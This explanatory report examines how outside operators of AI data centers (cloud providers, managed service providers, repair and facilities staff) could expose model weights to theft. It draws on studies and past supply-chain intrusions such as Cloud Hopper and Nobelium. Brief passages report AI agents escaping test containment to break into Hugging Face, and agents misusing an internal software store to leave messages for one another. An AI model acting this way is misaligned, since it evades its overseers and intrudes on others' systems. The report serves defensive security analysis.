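# Outsourced data center operations and the theft of AI model weights

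## What are model weights, and who runs the machines that hold them?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. The largest models have trillions of them, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Companies that develop leading models guard the weights closely, but they rarely own and run all the facilities, machines and software that hold them. Other companies construct the buildings, maintain power and cooling, replace broken servers and administer software. An outside operator is any company, other than the model's owner, that runs part of the facility, machines or software. Each one needs some access to do its work. As models become more valuable, it matters more how close that access comes to the weights and what happens when somebody abuses it.

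### Weights, checkpoints and copies

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and multiplies those numbers by its weights in layer after layer to produce a probability for each possible next token. The program that does this is fairly short. Nearly everything that distinguishes a good model from a bad one is in the weights, which are stored in ordinary files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) already put leading models in the terabyte range and predicted that they would grow substantially.

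There is always more than one copy of a model's weights. Training occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of them fail, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights from which training can resume. A checkpoint usually also records the state of the training algorithm, which makes it bigger than the weights alone. Early checkpoints perform poorly, but a late one may be nearly as good as the finished model, and a thief with some computing power could train it further. Once the model is in service, each group of chips that answers users needs the weights in its own memory. The owner therefore has to protect many copies, some in storage and some in use, on equipment that different companies may look after.

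The reason to steal a model's weights is mostly to avoid the cost of training it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Those models are long out of date, but the figures illustrate how much more expensive training is than the use a thief would make of the weights. Besides the weights, a thief needs only chips to run them on and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which RAND thought an attacker might work out from the structure of the weights.

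A copy also frees its holder from supervision. A developer that serves a model from its own systems can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do either for a copy on someone else's machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that many safeguards are in the weights themselves or in closely attached layers, so they are taken along with the weights. The agenda also treats theft as a matter between states, since a rival could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage. That is the high end of the possible loss, because the thief gets the model only as it was when copied, while the owner goes on training better ones.

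The size of model weights makes them easier to defend, up to a point. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), called weights "uniquely defensible assets" because nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and because moving so much data unnoticed is hard. One natural defense against exfiltration, the unauthorized transfer of data out of an organization's systems, is an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. But two terabytes also fits on an ordinary portable drive, so file size helps most where somebody is measuring how much data leaves.

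### Imitation and research secrets

Much of what the press describes as stealing AI models is distillation, in which a company sends a model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to answer similarly. The company never obtains the original weights. Its own model has different weights but behaves similarly, at least on the kinds of questions the company asked, and the company still has to pay for training.

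Distillation is common and often legitimate, and the dispute is over who does it, to whose model, and how. In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of drawing billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, against the American developers' terms of use (NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). Cloud providers were involved as sellers of access to the models. The people who repair the servers played no part, so stricter control over who enters a data hall would have made no difference. Developers have to deal with distillation by checking who their customers are and what they ask for.

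A third kind of loss is the theft of research secrets, the ideas behind a model, such as its architecture, its training methods, and the tricks that make training efficient. As RAND pointed out, an architecture contains far less information than the weights, and an engineer can carry it out in their head. More people also need to know the architecture than need access to the weights. Someone who steals these secrets still needs chips and data to train a model. An intruder in a developer's email or a departing researcher may do great damage by taking such secrets without accessing the weights, so a breach at an AI company is not by itself evidence that weights were at risk.

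### The companies around a cluster

Leading models run on clusters, which are large groups of servers full of AI chips, joined by fast networks so that they can work on one job. IAPS described specialized data centers with hundreds of thousands of chips. Several kinds of company may be involved in a single data center.

The model developer trains the model and usually owns the weights. A cloud provider supplies the servers and rents out computing on them. It may own its building or rent space from a colocation landlord, a company that sells space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines. Facilities contractors maintain the electrical and cooling equipment. The hardware vendor's support staff diagnose and replace faulty parts. A managed service provider, or MSP, administers other organizations' computer systems under contract, usually remotely. These parties' access ranges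 from the cooling pipes in a locked hall to the servers themselves.

According to company announcements from 2025, two large American sites have very different arrangements. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built a data center on a campus prepared by the energy company Lancium. Oracle runs its cloud there on Nvidia machines, and OpenAI uses the computing power. In Indiana, Amazon built the data centers for its Project Rainier, filled them with chips of its own design and runs the cloud, with Anthropic as the customer. At these sites, OpenAI depends on several companies, while Anthropic depends on Amazon and whichever contractors and suppliers Amazon uses.

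The chain can be longer for smaller firms, and harder for the customer to see. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) explains that the workplace software company used another company, Fireworks AI, to run open-weight models (models whose developers have published the weights) inside its product. Fireworks kept some of its research and development machines with an outside cloud provider. Attackers reached those machines through the provider in October 2026, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Notion had a contract with Fireworks, but it is much less clear whether Notion had any say over the cloud provider.

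Most outside operators have no reason to open a weight file. They work through the management plane, the systems and networks that administrators use to configure, monitor and repair a cluster. These are distinct from the systems and networks that do the computing, but somebody who can reconfigure a machine may be able to affect whatever runs on it. IAPS named management networks among the channels through which weights could leave a data center.

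Three kinds of system come up repeatedly in accounts of intrusions. A baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small processor on a server that lets administrators monitor and control the server remotely, independently of its operating system. Remote monitoring and management software, or RMM software, lets an administrator monitor and control many customers' machines from one console. MSPs depend on it because it lets a small staff serve many clients, but it also means that one stolen login can put all of those clients at risk. Operational technology, or OT, is the set of systems that control power, cooling and other physical equipment. OT does not store weights, but the cluster cannot run without it.

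Owners can limit what all these people and programs can do. The oldest method, least privilege, gives each person or program only the access its task needs. Two-person control requires two authorized people for a sensitive action. Confidential computing, a newer method, uses hardware to keep data isolated from the machine's operator while the machine is processing it. It goes together with attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which hardware and software a machine is running. RAND saw an opening for such measures because most uses of a model do not require free access to read the full weights. For example, a program that answers users' questions needs to send text to the model and receive text back, but it does not need a command for copying the weights.

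### RAND's five security levels

The level of security needed depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should probably be able to stop attackers of the matching class.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
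| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organizations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state organizations in their top-priority operations |

RAND acknowledged that the levels are expert judgment. Its team interviewed 32 people, asked them which attackers could carry out which kinds of attack, and rounded the averages. The classes mark points along a continuum. Only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats, the field most relevant to a contractor with a badge. The recommendations are for AI developers and don't explain how a developer would get its landlord or cloud provider up to the same level.

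Outside operators are also hard to place on the scale. A technician who decides to sell what they can reach counts as an insider, at SL3. If a foreign intelligence service recruits the same technician or steals their password, the attack falls under SL4 or SL5, though the access is identical. IAPS judged that AI data centers were not on track to be secure against advanced states. It said that some of the most urgent weaknesses to fix were those where responsibility is spread across several vendors and providers. It also noted that Chinese state hackers had stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years. A long dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and discovery, lets an attacker move slowly. SL5, which now has a draft standard, is meant for state attackers at their most determined.

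### What has been stolen so far

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The finding appears in a discussion of closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and apparently covers only those.

RAND wrote in 2024 that a model among the best of its day had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice, referring to Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak involved a break-in at a data center. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers when a copy appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive attributed the second leak to an employee of a customer with early access. We can learn little about thieves from these leaks,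 but they are rather good evidence that an owner who shares weights with other organizations depends on everyone who works there to protect them.

The absence of confirmed thefts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company may not notice a theft, or may notice and keep quiet. IAPS noted that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker acted alone and had no link to a foreign government. When IAPS wrote, most AI companies had no duty to report such incidents.

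Two sets of events in 2026 bear on whether the finding still holds. In July an OpenAI agent, an AI program working on its own, escaped its containment during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that the agent got into Hugging Face's backend and into an isolated testing environment on another provider's infrastructure. These break-ins do not establish that anyone took weights, and a copy of a model that its developer already gives away would be no loss.

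The two October breaches at Fireworks come closer. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on October 6, attackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. The second, on October 23 and 24, came through the outside cloud provider. On November 9 Fireworks acknowledged that the attackers had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as Bloomberg's reporters wrote in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, explicitly listed unfinished model weights among the data the attackers had accessed.

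The accounts disagree on which breach reached the models. Claims Journal put them under the first. Greig did not mention models, but placed the loss of datasets and "other AI-related data" in the second, and 杨 gave one list for both. This matters for assessing outside operators, because the weak point was Fireworks' own credentials if it was the first breach, but if it was the second, the attackers reached a customer's weights through a supplier's supplier. It is also unclear what "incomplete" means. The Chinese wording makes half-trained checkpoints more likely, but the English could also mean parts of files. "Accessed" also does not necessarily mean the models were copied.

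Nothing suggests that the attackers got a frontier developer's closed model. Fireworks (2026), announcing a funding round in July, described its business as helping companies train and serve custom models, increasingly built on open ones. Anyone can download the open models, but the changes customers make with their own data are private, and the attackers may well have reached those. They do not seem to have been looking for private weights, though. By 杨's account, they were a criminal gang after access tokens, which they could resell to people who wanted to use AI models at someone else's expense. The finding of Bengio and colleagues therefore still holds for the closed models it was about, but after this breach of a company that runs other people's models, it needs a qualification for private weights in general.

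## Which outside operators have access that comes near the weights?

Outside companies that administer servers, schedule jobs or run storage have access close to the weights. Companies that maintain power and cooling usually don't, although they can stop the machines. Repair staff are somewhere in between, and security researchers have published little about them. One company may do several of these jobs, so the type of company is a poor guide to its access.

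### Where the weights are

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) as a draft for public comment. The paper adapts a scheme that NIST had drawn up for supercomputers and divides the computing side of an AI data center into four zones.

The computing zone contains the servers and their AI chips. During training, the weights sit in fast memory attached to the chips. When the model answers users, the chips often have to reload the weights for each token they produce. The storage zone holds training data, saved models and checkpoints, on anything from a server's own disks to large shared systems.

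The access zone is the entrance, where users and administrators log in, a gateway passes users' questions to the model, and special transfer machines move bulk data in and out. Weights don't need to be stored in this zone, but a copy that arrives or leaves by the approved route passes through it.

The management zone contains the tools for configuring, monitoring and scheduling the other three zones. Administrators log in through the access zone and work from the management zone, and most outside operators who need a login would do the same. The management zone is the one zone that doesn't need to hold weights, but an operator working there can still control the machines that do.

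Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" in which users, model owners and data center operators each need protection from the others, and they count contractors among the insiders who could steal a model. They don't say which company should run which zone. They also leave out the building, its power and cooling, the supply chain and the operating staff, which NIST is covering in separate work. Their draft therefore covers the machines well, but it is a poor guide to the people whom outside companies send to maintain them.

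### The management plane and the checkpoints

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's gap analysis, describes the management plane as a "blast radius multiplier", meaning that it increases the damage one breach can do. The management plane includes the BMCs, the scheduling software, the network controls and the systems that update firmware (the low-level software built into hardware). Administrators use these tools to change many machines at once, and an intruder could do the same, whereas breaking into an ordinary server gives an intruder only that server. The risk is greater in a training cluster because its servers are nearly identical and all work on the same job, so a command that works on one will probably work on the rest.

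The analysis also found that traffic inside a training cluster is so heavy that the usual methods of dividing a network and inspecting what crosses it become less useful. An intruder who has got in through the management plane may therefore meet fewer checks than in an office network. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management plane as "Tier-0", the category for systems that control all the others. This means isolating the management networks, restricting access to the BMCs, monitoring where possible and vetting firmware suppliers.

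The think tank also advises operators to treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strong controls on who can read or alter it, because each checkpoint is a "portable copy of the model" and an intruder who can read the storage doesn't need access to the chips. These controls are awkward to apply. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so the cluster has to save checkpoints often and read them back quickly.

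The gap analysis considers a data center with one owner and one tenant, used only for training. It doesn't examine outsourcing, and mainly argues that common security standards were not written for such sites. Its point about the management plane applies at least as strongly where an outside company holds some of the logins, because the tools are just as powerful and more people can use them.

### Monitoring and job scheduling

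One operator can do nearly all of this work. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI computing, publishes a list of its own and its customers' responsibilities. CoreWeave manages power, cooling, the network, servers, repairs, drivers, the scheduler and the storage systems, while customers manage their own jobs and data. Each kind of work CoreWeave does requires different access.

Monitoring requires the least access. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, offers a service called Fleet Intelligence, in which a small program on each server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. The readings include power use, temperature, errors, and how busy the chips are, but no model weights. The program collects only data about the machine and can't change the server's settings. NVIDIA has published the program's source code so that customers can check this.

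Monitoring data can still reveal a lot about a customer. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, tested "neoclouds", specialist companies that rent out AI chips, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. One provider gave them a dashboard for monitoring their own machines, but the dashboard's credential also gave access to the logs and measurements of every customer, including banks, telecom companies and a national intelligence agency. The testers could see how hard each customer's chips were working, project names, and how many requests some models were receiving. That information would be valuable to a spy and might help a thief choose a target, but neither could use it to run a model.

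Monitoring can bring an outside operator close to the weights unless the monitoring program is limited to reading machine data. The program runs on the same servers as the model, and intruders have misused other companies' monitoring and management tools.

Operators who run job scheduling have access much closer to the weights. A scheduler decides which programs run on which servers, and Guo and Tomlinson name Slurm and Kubernetes as the common choices. To start a job that loads a model, the scheduler needs access to machines that can read the model's files, and whoever administers the scheduler can usually start other programs there too. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore counts this software as part of the management plane. CoreWeave runs the scheduler for customers of its managed service, who cannot alter it.

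Nanos and colleagues found a provider with several customers sharing the same scheduling software, on a cluster whose installed programs were more than two years out of date. Using two of their own accounts, they showed that one customer could run programs in another's area. Another customer on that system was a company that sold access to open models. An attacker would have gained nothing by stealing open weights, but a private model in the same position would have been exposed to other customers as well as to the provider.

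### BMC administration

A BMC administrator can control a server at a level below its operating system. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a BMC can change startup settings, install firmware and control how the machine boots. These powers are useful because administrators may need to recover a failed server hundreds of miles away. But tampered firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

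NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* gives an idea of how far this access can extend. The company's offensive security team examined a BMC firmware package common in data center servers, found 18 vulnerabilities, and built nine programs that successfully exploited flaws in it. In its tests, the team got from the BMC into the server's own operating system. The review didn't involve a model, but a model's program runs under the operating system, and someone with full control of the operating system can ordinarily read what the program reads.

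NVIDIA reported the flaws to the firmware's vendor, American Megatrends, which patched them and coordinated fixes with its customers. Servers whose operators installed the updates should no longer have those 18 flaws. The review covered only one firmware package. The NIST draft cites the same review for its list of BMC threats, so the draft adds no independent evidence on this point.

NVIDIA's defensive advice is mostly ordinary maintenance. The company advises operators to keep BMCs on isolated management networks, never expose them to the internet, install firmware updates promptly, and watch for unexpected logins or changes to firmware and settings. It also advises them to ask suppliers how they build and test the firmware, and to insist on basic protections that other software has had for years. A model owner who rents servers depends on the provider for most of this. Nanos and colleagues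 list BMC networks left open to customers among the mistakes they found.

A BMC administrator is well placed to commit sabotage as well as theft. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reported a warning from the security firm Eclypsium that someone who tampers with the firmware and software beneath a running model could bias its output, for example toward writing insecure code.

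### Storage support and hardware repair

Storage support staff come nearest to the weights at rest, because they administer the systems that hold models and checkpoints. CoreWeave says it accesses customers' data "only as needed for critical operations", a promise about conduct that implies some access is possible. The company also says it encrypts stored data and lets customers manage their own keys where that option is available.

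How well encryption protects the weights depends on who holds the keys. If the provider holds them, encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against the provider's own administrators. If only the customer holds them, a storage administrator can't read the files. The weights still have to be decrypted before the model can run, so people who control the servers remain a risk.

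Hardware repair is harder to classify. Hardware fails so often that repair never stops. CoreWeave detects faults, takes bad servers out of use and replaces parts without waiting for the customer to ask. A technician needs to handle the machine and may need a diagnostic login, but doesn't need to read files. Memory on an AI chip loses its contents when the power is off, so a faulty chip that has been removed contains no weights. A disk keeps its contents, and a server's own disks may well hold a copy of the model. If the disk is encrypted, a technician can't read it without the key.

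This is an inference from how the hardware works. Guo and Tomlinson put personnel outside the scope of their draft, and when they discuss insiders they don't distinguish technicians who handle the hardware from administrators who log in to it. Servers can also carry problems from one customer to the next. Nanos and colleagues saw signs that one provider was passing machines between customers without setting them up afresh, so one customer's software might remain on a machine when the next customer used it.

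### Power and cooling

Staff who look after a building's OT need to control chillers, pumps, backup batteries and power distribution equipment. Manufacturers often want remote access as well, for maintenance. Two studies from 2026 examined how much of this equipment is exposed to the internet.

*An Invisible Attack Surface*, by the security company TrendAI, counted 6,300 industrial and building control devices that were reachable from the internet and within a kilometer of 1,063 US data centers. The company took the data centers' coordinates from a Business Insider investigation and looked for nearby devices in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment. It filtered almost 74,000 raw records to remove decoys and mistakes, and did not probe or break into any device.

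The devices that the study calls "nearby" may not be in data centers, because an internet address is usually mapped to wherever the internet provider registered it, often the middle of a city. About 92% of the 6,300 devices shared just 15 points on the map, all close to official city centers. TrendAI acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether a device was inside a data center or in the office building next door. By its breakdown, only 100 of the 1,063 data centers had any such device within a kilometer. The best sign that some of the equipment belongs to data centers is a group of 16 devices from Vertiv and Liebert, brands that specialize in data center power and cooling.

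TrendAI also found exposed devices near 43 (13.1%) of the data centers permitted since 2021, compared with 13 (4.9%) of those from before 2010, and suggested that the rush to build was one explanation. Given how the study measured distance, the difference may have more to do with where companies have been building than with how carefully they built. TrendAI argued that the uncertainty over location strengthens its main finding, but that argument is hard to accept.

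Claroty's *State of CPS Security* has better data for this purpose, because the company analyzed more than 750,000 devices inside large data centers. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which include OT.) Of 174,577 devices for power, cooling and other infrastructure, only 993 were directly exposed to the internet, but another 32,157, or 18%, were one step away from a system with risky outside connections. Among the units that feed electricity to individual server racks, that share was 41%. Claroty and TrendAI both sell products for finding such exposures, so neither is disinterested, though a higher figure for direct exposure would have suited Claroty's business better.

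An exposed system has not necessarily been broken into, and an intruder who got into a cooling system might not be able to reach a model from there. The harm both companies describe is mainly disruption: servers overheat, racks lose power, and customers lose service. For a model owner, that could halt a training run and lose the work done since the last checkpoint, but it would not normally lead to the theft of a model.

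TrendAI found that most of the exposed devices used ordinary business internet connections, separate from the data centers' own networks. It presented this as a weakness, because the firewalls around the servers don't protect the chillers. But the separation also makes it harder to get from the chillers to the servers. That protection disappears if somebody joins the two networks or gives a building contractor a login to both. TrendAI cited the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, which began with a cooling contractor's stolen login and affected 40 million payment cards.

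Listed by the access that the work requires, the jobs compare as follows.

| Job | Access the work needs | How near the weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Readings from a program on each server | Far, as long as the program can only read machine data | NVIDIA |
| Job scheduling | Power to start programs across the cluster | Near | Foundation for American Innovation; Nanos and colleagues |
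| BMC administration | Remote control of startup, firmware and power | Near, by way of the operating system | NVIDIA; Guo and Tomlinson |
| Storage support | Administration of the systems that hold models and checkpoints | Nearest, unless only the owner has the encryption keys | Foundation for American Innovation; CoreWeave |
| Hardware repair | Physical contact with servers and parts | Near for disks, otherwise fairly far | Inference from the hardware |
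| Building systems | Control of power, cooling and other equipment | Far from the weights, but at the power switch | TrendAI; Claroty |

### Does outsourcing raise the risk?

Someone has to do every job in the table, whether or not the model's owner outsources it. Outsourcing adds another organization's logins, remote-access software and employees, and often its subcontractors too. The owner has less say over whom that organization hires and may not be able to see its logs. All of this gives an attacker more ways in. Whether the weights are less safe overall depends on how well the owner would have done the same work.

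The strongest evidence against outside operators comes from Nanos and colleagues, who tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. They looked only for setup mistakes and vulnerabilities that were already public, some for more than three years, and found many. On one cluster, a single provider key gave full control of every server. They knew of only one neocloud that paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. All the providers fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that they were doing so within the testers' 90-day deadline, although some needed a lot of prompting.

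These findings are better evidence about the risks of sharing a cluster than about the risks of outsourcing one. Many of the worst involved one customer seeing or reaching another, which can't happen in a cluster with only one customer. According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier developers rent whole machines without the provider's software on them and generally give the provider read-only access. The provider with the single key also told the testers that it had rushed to hand over the cluster and hadn't finished preparing it for normal use. Nobody ran the same tests on clusters that developers operate themselves, so there is no baseline to compare these results with.

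The case for specialists is that they have scale and practice that a small developer with a few hundred chips would struggle to match. CoreWeave says that it operates more than 40 data centers and that its staff get access only as needed and according to their role. These are the company's own claims, but it has also passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. A large operator can employ people who only secure firmware or networks, and when they find a fault they can fix it for every customer. NVIDIA also runs a program that tells members about flaws before they become public, and Nanos and colleagues urge providers to join.

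The quality of specialists varies widely, though. In one comparison of software versions, Microsoft's Azure passed all four checks, while a provider near the bottom of SemiAnalysis's ratings failed all four. But in other tests, Azure's NVIDIA driver was below the minimum version. Customers therefore can't rely on a provider's good reputation to know whether the particular cluster they rent is up to date.

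We also can't assume that a developer would notice trouble in its own systems. In Nanos and colleagues' account of the OpenAI incident, agents in training began misusing an internal software store on May 8, 2026, and later left messages for one another there. OpenAI found out on July 4, eight weeks later, and cleaned up, but the agents were back within days. They were not trying to steal weights, and few intruders would behave like them, but the episode reflects poorly on in-house monitoring at one of the world's best-funded developers.

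Outsourcing can reduce the risk of theft if it divides access between two companies. If an outside company runs the servers but only the owner controls the encryption keys and the accounts that can read models, a corrupt employee at either company would have only part of what a theft requires, whereas an in-house administrator might have all of it. This division depends on technical limits, which an operator with full control of the BMCs may be able to get around. Giving the operator read-only access is safer, but then the owner's staff must do the administration that specialists are supposed to do better.

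For a small company with few security staff, a competent outside specialist is probably the safer choice, though a careless one is clearly worse than a modest in-house setup. A frontier developer that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services, by contrast, can afford good administrators of its own, and each outside account with power over the management plane or the checkpoints gives those services another person to recruit or another password to steal. Such a developer can outsource cooling, power and read-only monitoring with much less danger to the weights, if it can tolerate an occasional shutdown.

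## What happened when attackers used service providers' accounts?

Attackers have several times used a service provider's accounts to break into its customers' systems. One campaign hit some of the world's largest companies, and another hit nearly a thousand organizations, most of them small. The attackers gained access to email, documents and trade secrets, though no report of these cases mentions model weights. But the providers had standing access to other companies' systems, as outside operators do in an AI data center, so the cases are a fair guide to what can happen when an attacker obtains that access.

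### How one provider's credentials open many systems

A provider with many customers needs access to each one's systems, and it normally keeps the credentials, such as passwords and keys, on its own systems. An attacker who steals them gets the provider's access to every customer they cover. The customer's firewall doesn't help much, because the customer has set it to let the provider through. The attacker's logins don't look unusual either, because the provider logs in all the time. BAE Systems (2017), a defense company that investigated the earliest of these campaigns, compared the network link between provider and customer to a window that attackers can jump through if the companies neglect their security.

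In older arrangements, the provider's staff have administrator logins and a network connection to the customer's machines. Cloud platforms added delegated administration, in which a customer authorizes the provider's staff to manage its cloud account from their own accounts. Software can also have access. For example, a backup program logs in with an application credential, which is a secret or certificate that belongs to the program rather than to a person. Once an administrator approves the program, it can log in by itself.

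Multi-factor authentication, one of the most common protections against stolen passwords, does not protect application credentials. It asks a person who is logging in for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Digital Matters' *MSP Process Breach Reaches Client Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) explains that a program has nobody to prompt, so anyone who holds its secret can act as the program. In both of the main 2026 cases, the attackers successfully used stolen application credentials. They also tried to guess people's passwords, but investigators saw none of those attempts succeed.

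### Cloud Hopper

Cloud Hopper was an espionage campaign by APT10, a hacking group that investigators and US prosecutors link to China. It is the closest precedent for the theft of model weights, because the group wanted trade secrets and tried to steal them unnoticed.

The hacking group APT10 reached its targets through their managed service providers (MSPs). According to *Operation Cloud Hopper*, an April 2017 report by PwC UK and BAE Systems, MSPs generally have "unfettered and direct access" to their clients' networks and may also store client data on their own machines. In December 2018, the US Department of Justice announced an indictment alleging that APT10 stole administrators' credentials from MSPs and used them to enter clients' systems (*Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*). The group often moved stolen data out through the MSPs, bypassing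 the clients' own defenses.

Nobody has a full count of the affected customers. Prosecutors listed 14 victim companies by industry without naming them, including a global bank or similar institution, a biotechnology company and a mining company. They said the victims were in at least 12 countries. PwC UK and BAE Systems wrote of potentially thousands of further victims, but they were estimating how many networks attackers could reach through the MSPs' access and had not found thousands of break-ins.

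Journalists named most of the companies involved. Five sources told Reuters that the hackers had breached Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and IBM and used the access against their clients (*China hacked HPE, IBM and then attacked clients*, 2018). Six months later, *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019) gave a much longer account of the campaign. In a summary of that investigation, the reporters named six more providers: Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC Technology. They also identified more than a dozen clients, including the telecoms company Ericsson and Huntington Ingalls, which builds ships for the US Navy. According to CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, the campaign affected five of the world's ten biggest technology service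 providers. Computing, a British trade publication, relayed further names from the Wall Street Journal, including the drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline and the mining company Rio Tinto. Fortune (2019) noted that it is impossible to say how many companies the hackers breached.

Dwell time is hard to state for similar reasons. Prosecutors dated the campaign against MSPs from about 2014 and alleged that the group's activity continued into 2018. PwC UK and BAE Systems were almost certain that the campaign was under way from 2016 onward and thought it had likely started in 2014, while CERT-EU dated the breaches from 2010 to 2017. These dates cover the whole campaign, and intruders may have spent much less time in an individual victim's network or broken in several times. Ericsson's security staff, for example, dealt with five intrusions between 2014 and 2017.

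Ericsson is also the clearest example of a customer discovering the intrusion. According to Stubbs and colleagues, its team repelled a wave of attacks in 2015, found in September 2016 that the intruders had returned, and this time could see that they had entered through a connection to HPE. PwC UK and BAE Systems began helping victims late that year and worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to notify others. HPE seems to have had poor visibility into the intrusions. According to Computing's summary of the Wall Street Journal's findings, HPE was giving customers the all-clear while the hackers were re-entering the customers' networks unnoticed.

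No single measure seems to have ended the campaign. After a security company described APT10's main tool in 2013, the group changed tools and later came back on a larger scale. The 2017 report gave defenders thousands of signs to look for, but prosecutors alleged further activity in 2018. The indictment charged two men who lived in China. No court has tested its allegations at trial, and the Chinese government has denied any part in commercial theft.

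What the companies said in response to the investigation was often narrower than it sounds. Stubbs and colleagues collected these replies:

| Company | Role | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| HPE | Provider | It worked "diligently" for customers to limit the attack and protect their information |
| DXC | Provider | Neither DXC nor its clients had "experienced a material impact" |
| IBM | Provider | It had no evidence that the attacks compromised sensitive corporate data (an earlier statement; it declined to comment in 2019) |
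| Sabre, a travel reservation company | Client | It disclosed an incident in 2015, and an investigation found that nobody had accessed travelers' data |
| Huntington Ingalls | Client | It was confident that nobody had breached its data through HPE or DXC |
| Ericsson | Client | It had no evidence that anyone had used its systems in a successful attack on its customers |

Sabre's answer covers travelers' data but not trade secrets. Ericsson's answer is about its customers, so it leaves open what the intruders took from Ericsson itself. "Material impact" sounds like a financial reporting term, and a company could lose a valuable design without any effect on that year's accounts. Huntington Ingalls gave the firmest denial and may well have escaped harm, but it didn't explain how it knew.

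Stubbs and colleagues found that many victims never learned exactly what the hackers stole, and the reporters could not establish the full damage either. Senior Western intelligence officials told them that the toll was high, but outsiders can't check this. For a company whose main asset is a secret, this uncertainty may be the most worrying result. If the company doesn't know whether the secret was stolen, it can't judge how far a rival has caught up or whether to spend money on replacing what it lost.

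### Nobelium and the cloud resellers

Four years after the PwC and BAE report, Microsoft (2021) reported a similar campaign by Nobelium, which was targeting resellers and other companies that set up and manage cloud services for customers. The US government and others have identified Nobelium as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group was also behind the earlier attack on customers of the software company SolarWinds.

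The resellers' access came from delegated administration, as indicated by the title of Microsoft's companion post, *NOBELIUM targeting delegated administrative privileges to facilitate broader attacks* (2021). Nobelium went after the resellers' own logins, so it did not need a software flaw. Those logins would let it pose as a technology partner the customers already trusted.

Between May and October 2021, Microsoft notified more than 140 resellers and service providers that Nobelium had targeted them. It believed that the group had compromised as many as 14 of them and hoped to reach their customers through them, but it didn't say how many customers the group reached. The other providers apparently kept the attackers out, though Microsoft didn't explain why.

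Microsoft also reported 22,868 attacks on 609 of its customers between July 1 and October 19. That figure covers Nobelium's wider activity over the summer, and the reseller campaign was only one part of it. The success rate was in the "low single digits". If that rate refers to individual attacks, even 1% would mean more than 200 break-ins.

Microsoft first observed the campaign in May and described it publicly in October, when it considered the campaign to be in its early stages. Those dates span five months of known activity but don't show how long the attackers went undetected at any one reseller. Microsoft discovered the campaign itself, and was well placed to do so because it runs the platform that the resellers and their customers log in to.

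The campaign had no clear end, and Microsoft acknowledged that states would not stop such attacks overnight. In response, it added detection tools, offered resellers two years of a more secure login service for free, and audited unused privileged accounts. It also began testing a way for customers to give resellers narrower access. Before the campaign, in September 2020, Microsoft had changed its contracts to require multi-factor authentication from resellers, but as many as 14 providers still lost control of accounts within about a year. Microsoft did not say whether some resellers had failed to comply or the attackers had found a way past the requirement.

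### ConnectWise Cloud Backup

ConnectWise sells software and services to MSPs. One of its products, Cloud Backup (formerly SkyKick), copies customers' data from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office suite, so that they can restore it after an accident. Each organization that uses Microsoft 365 has its own area, called a tenant. In October 2026 an attacker used a credential belonging to Cloud Backup to enter customers' tenants.

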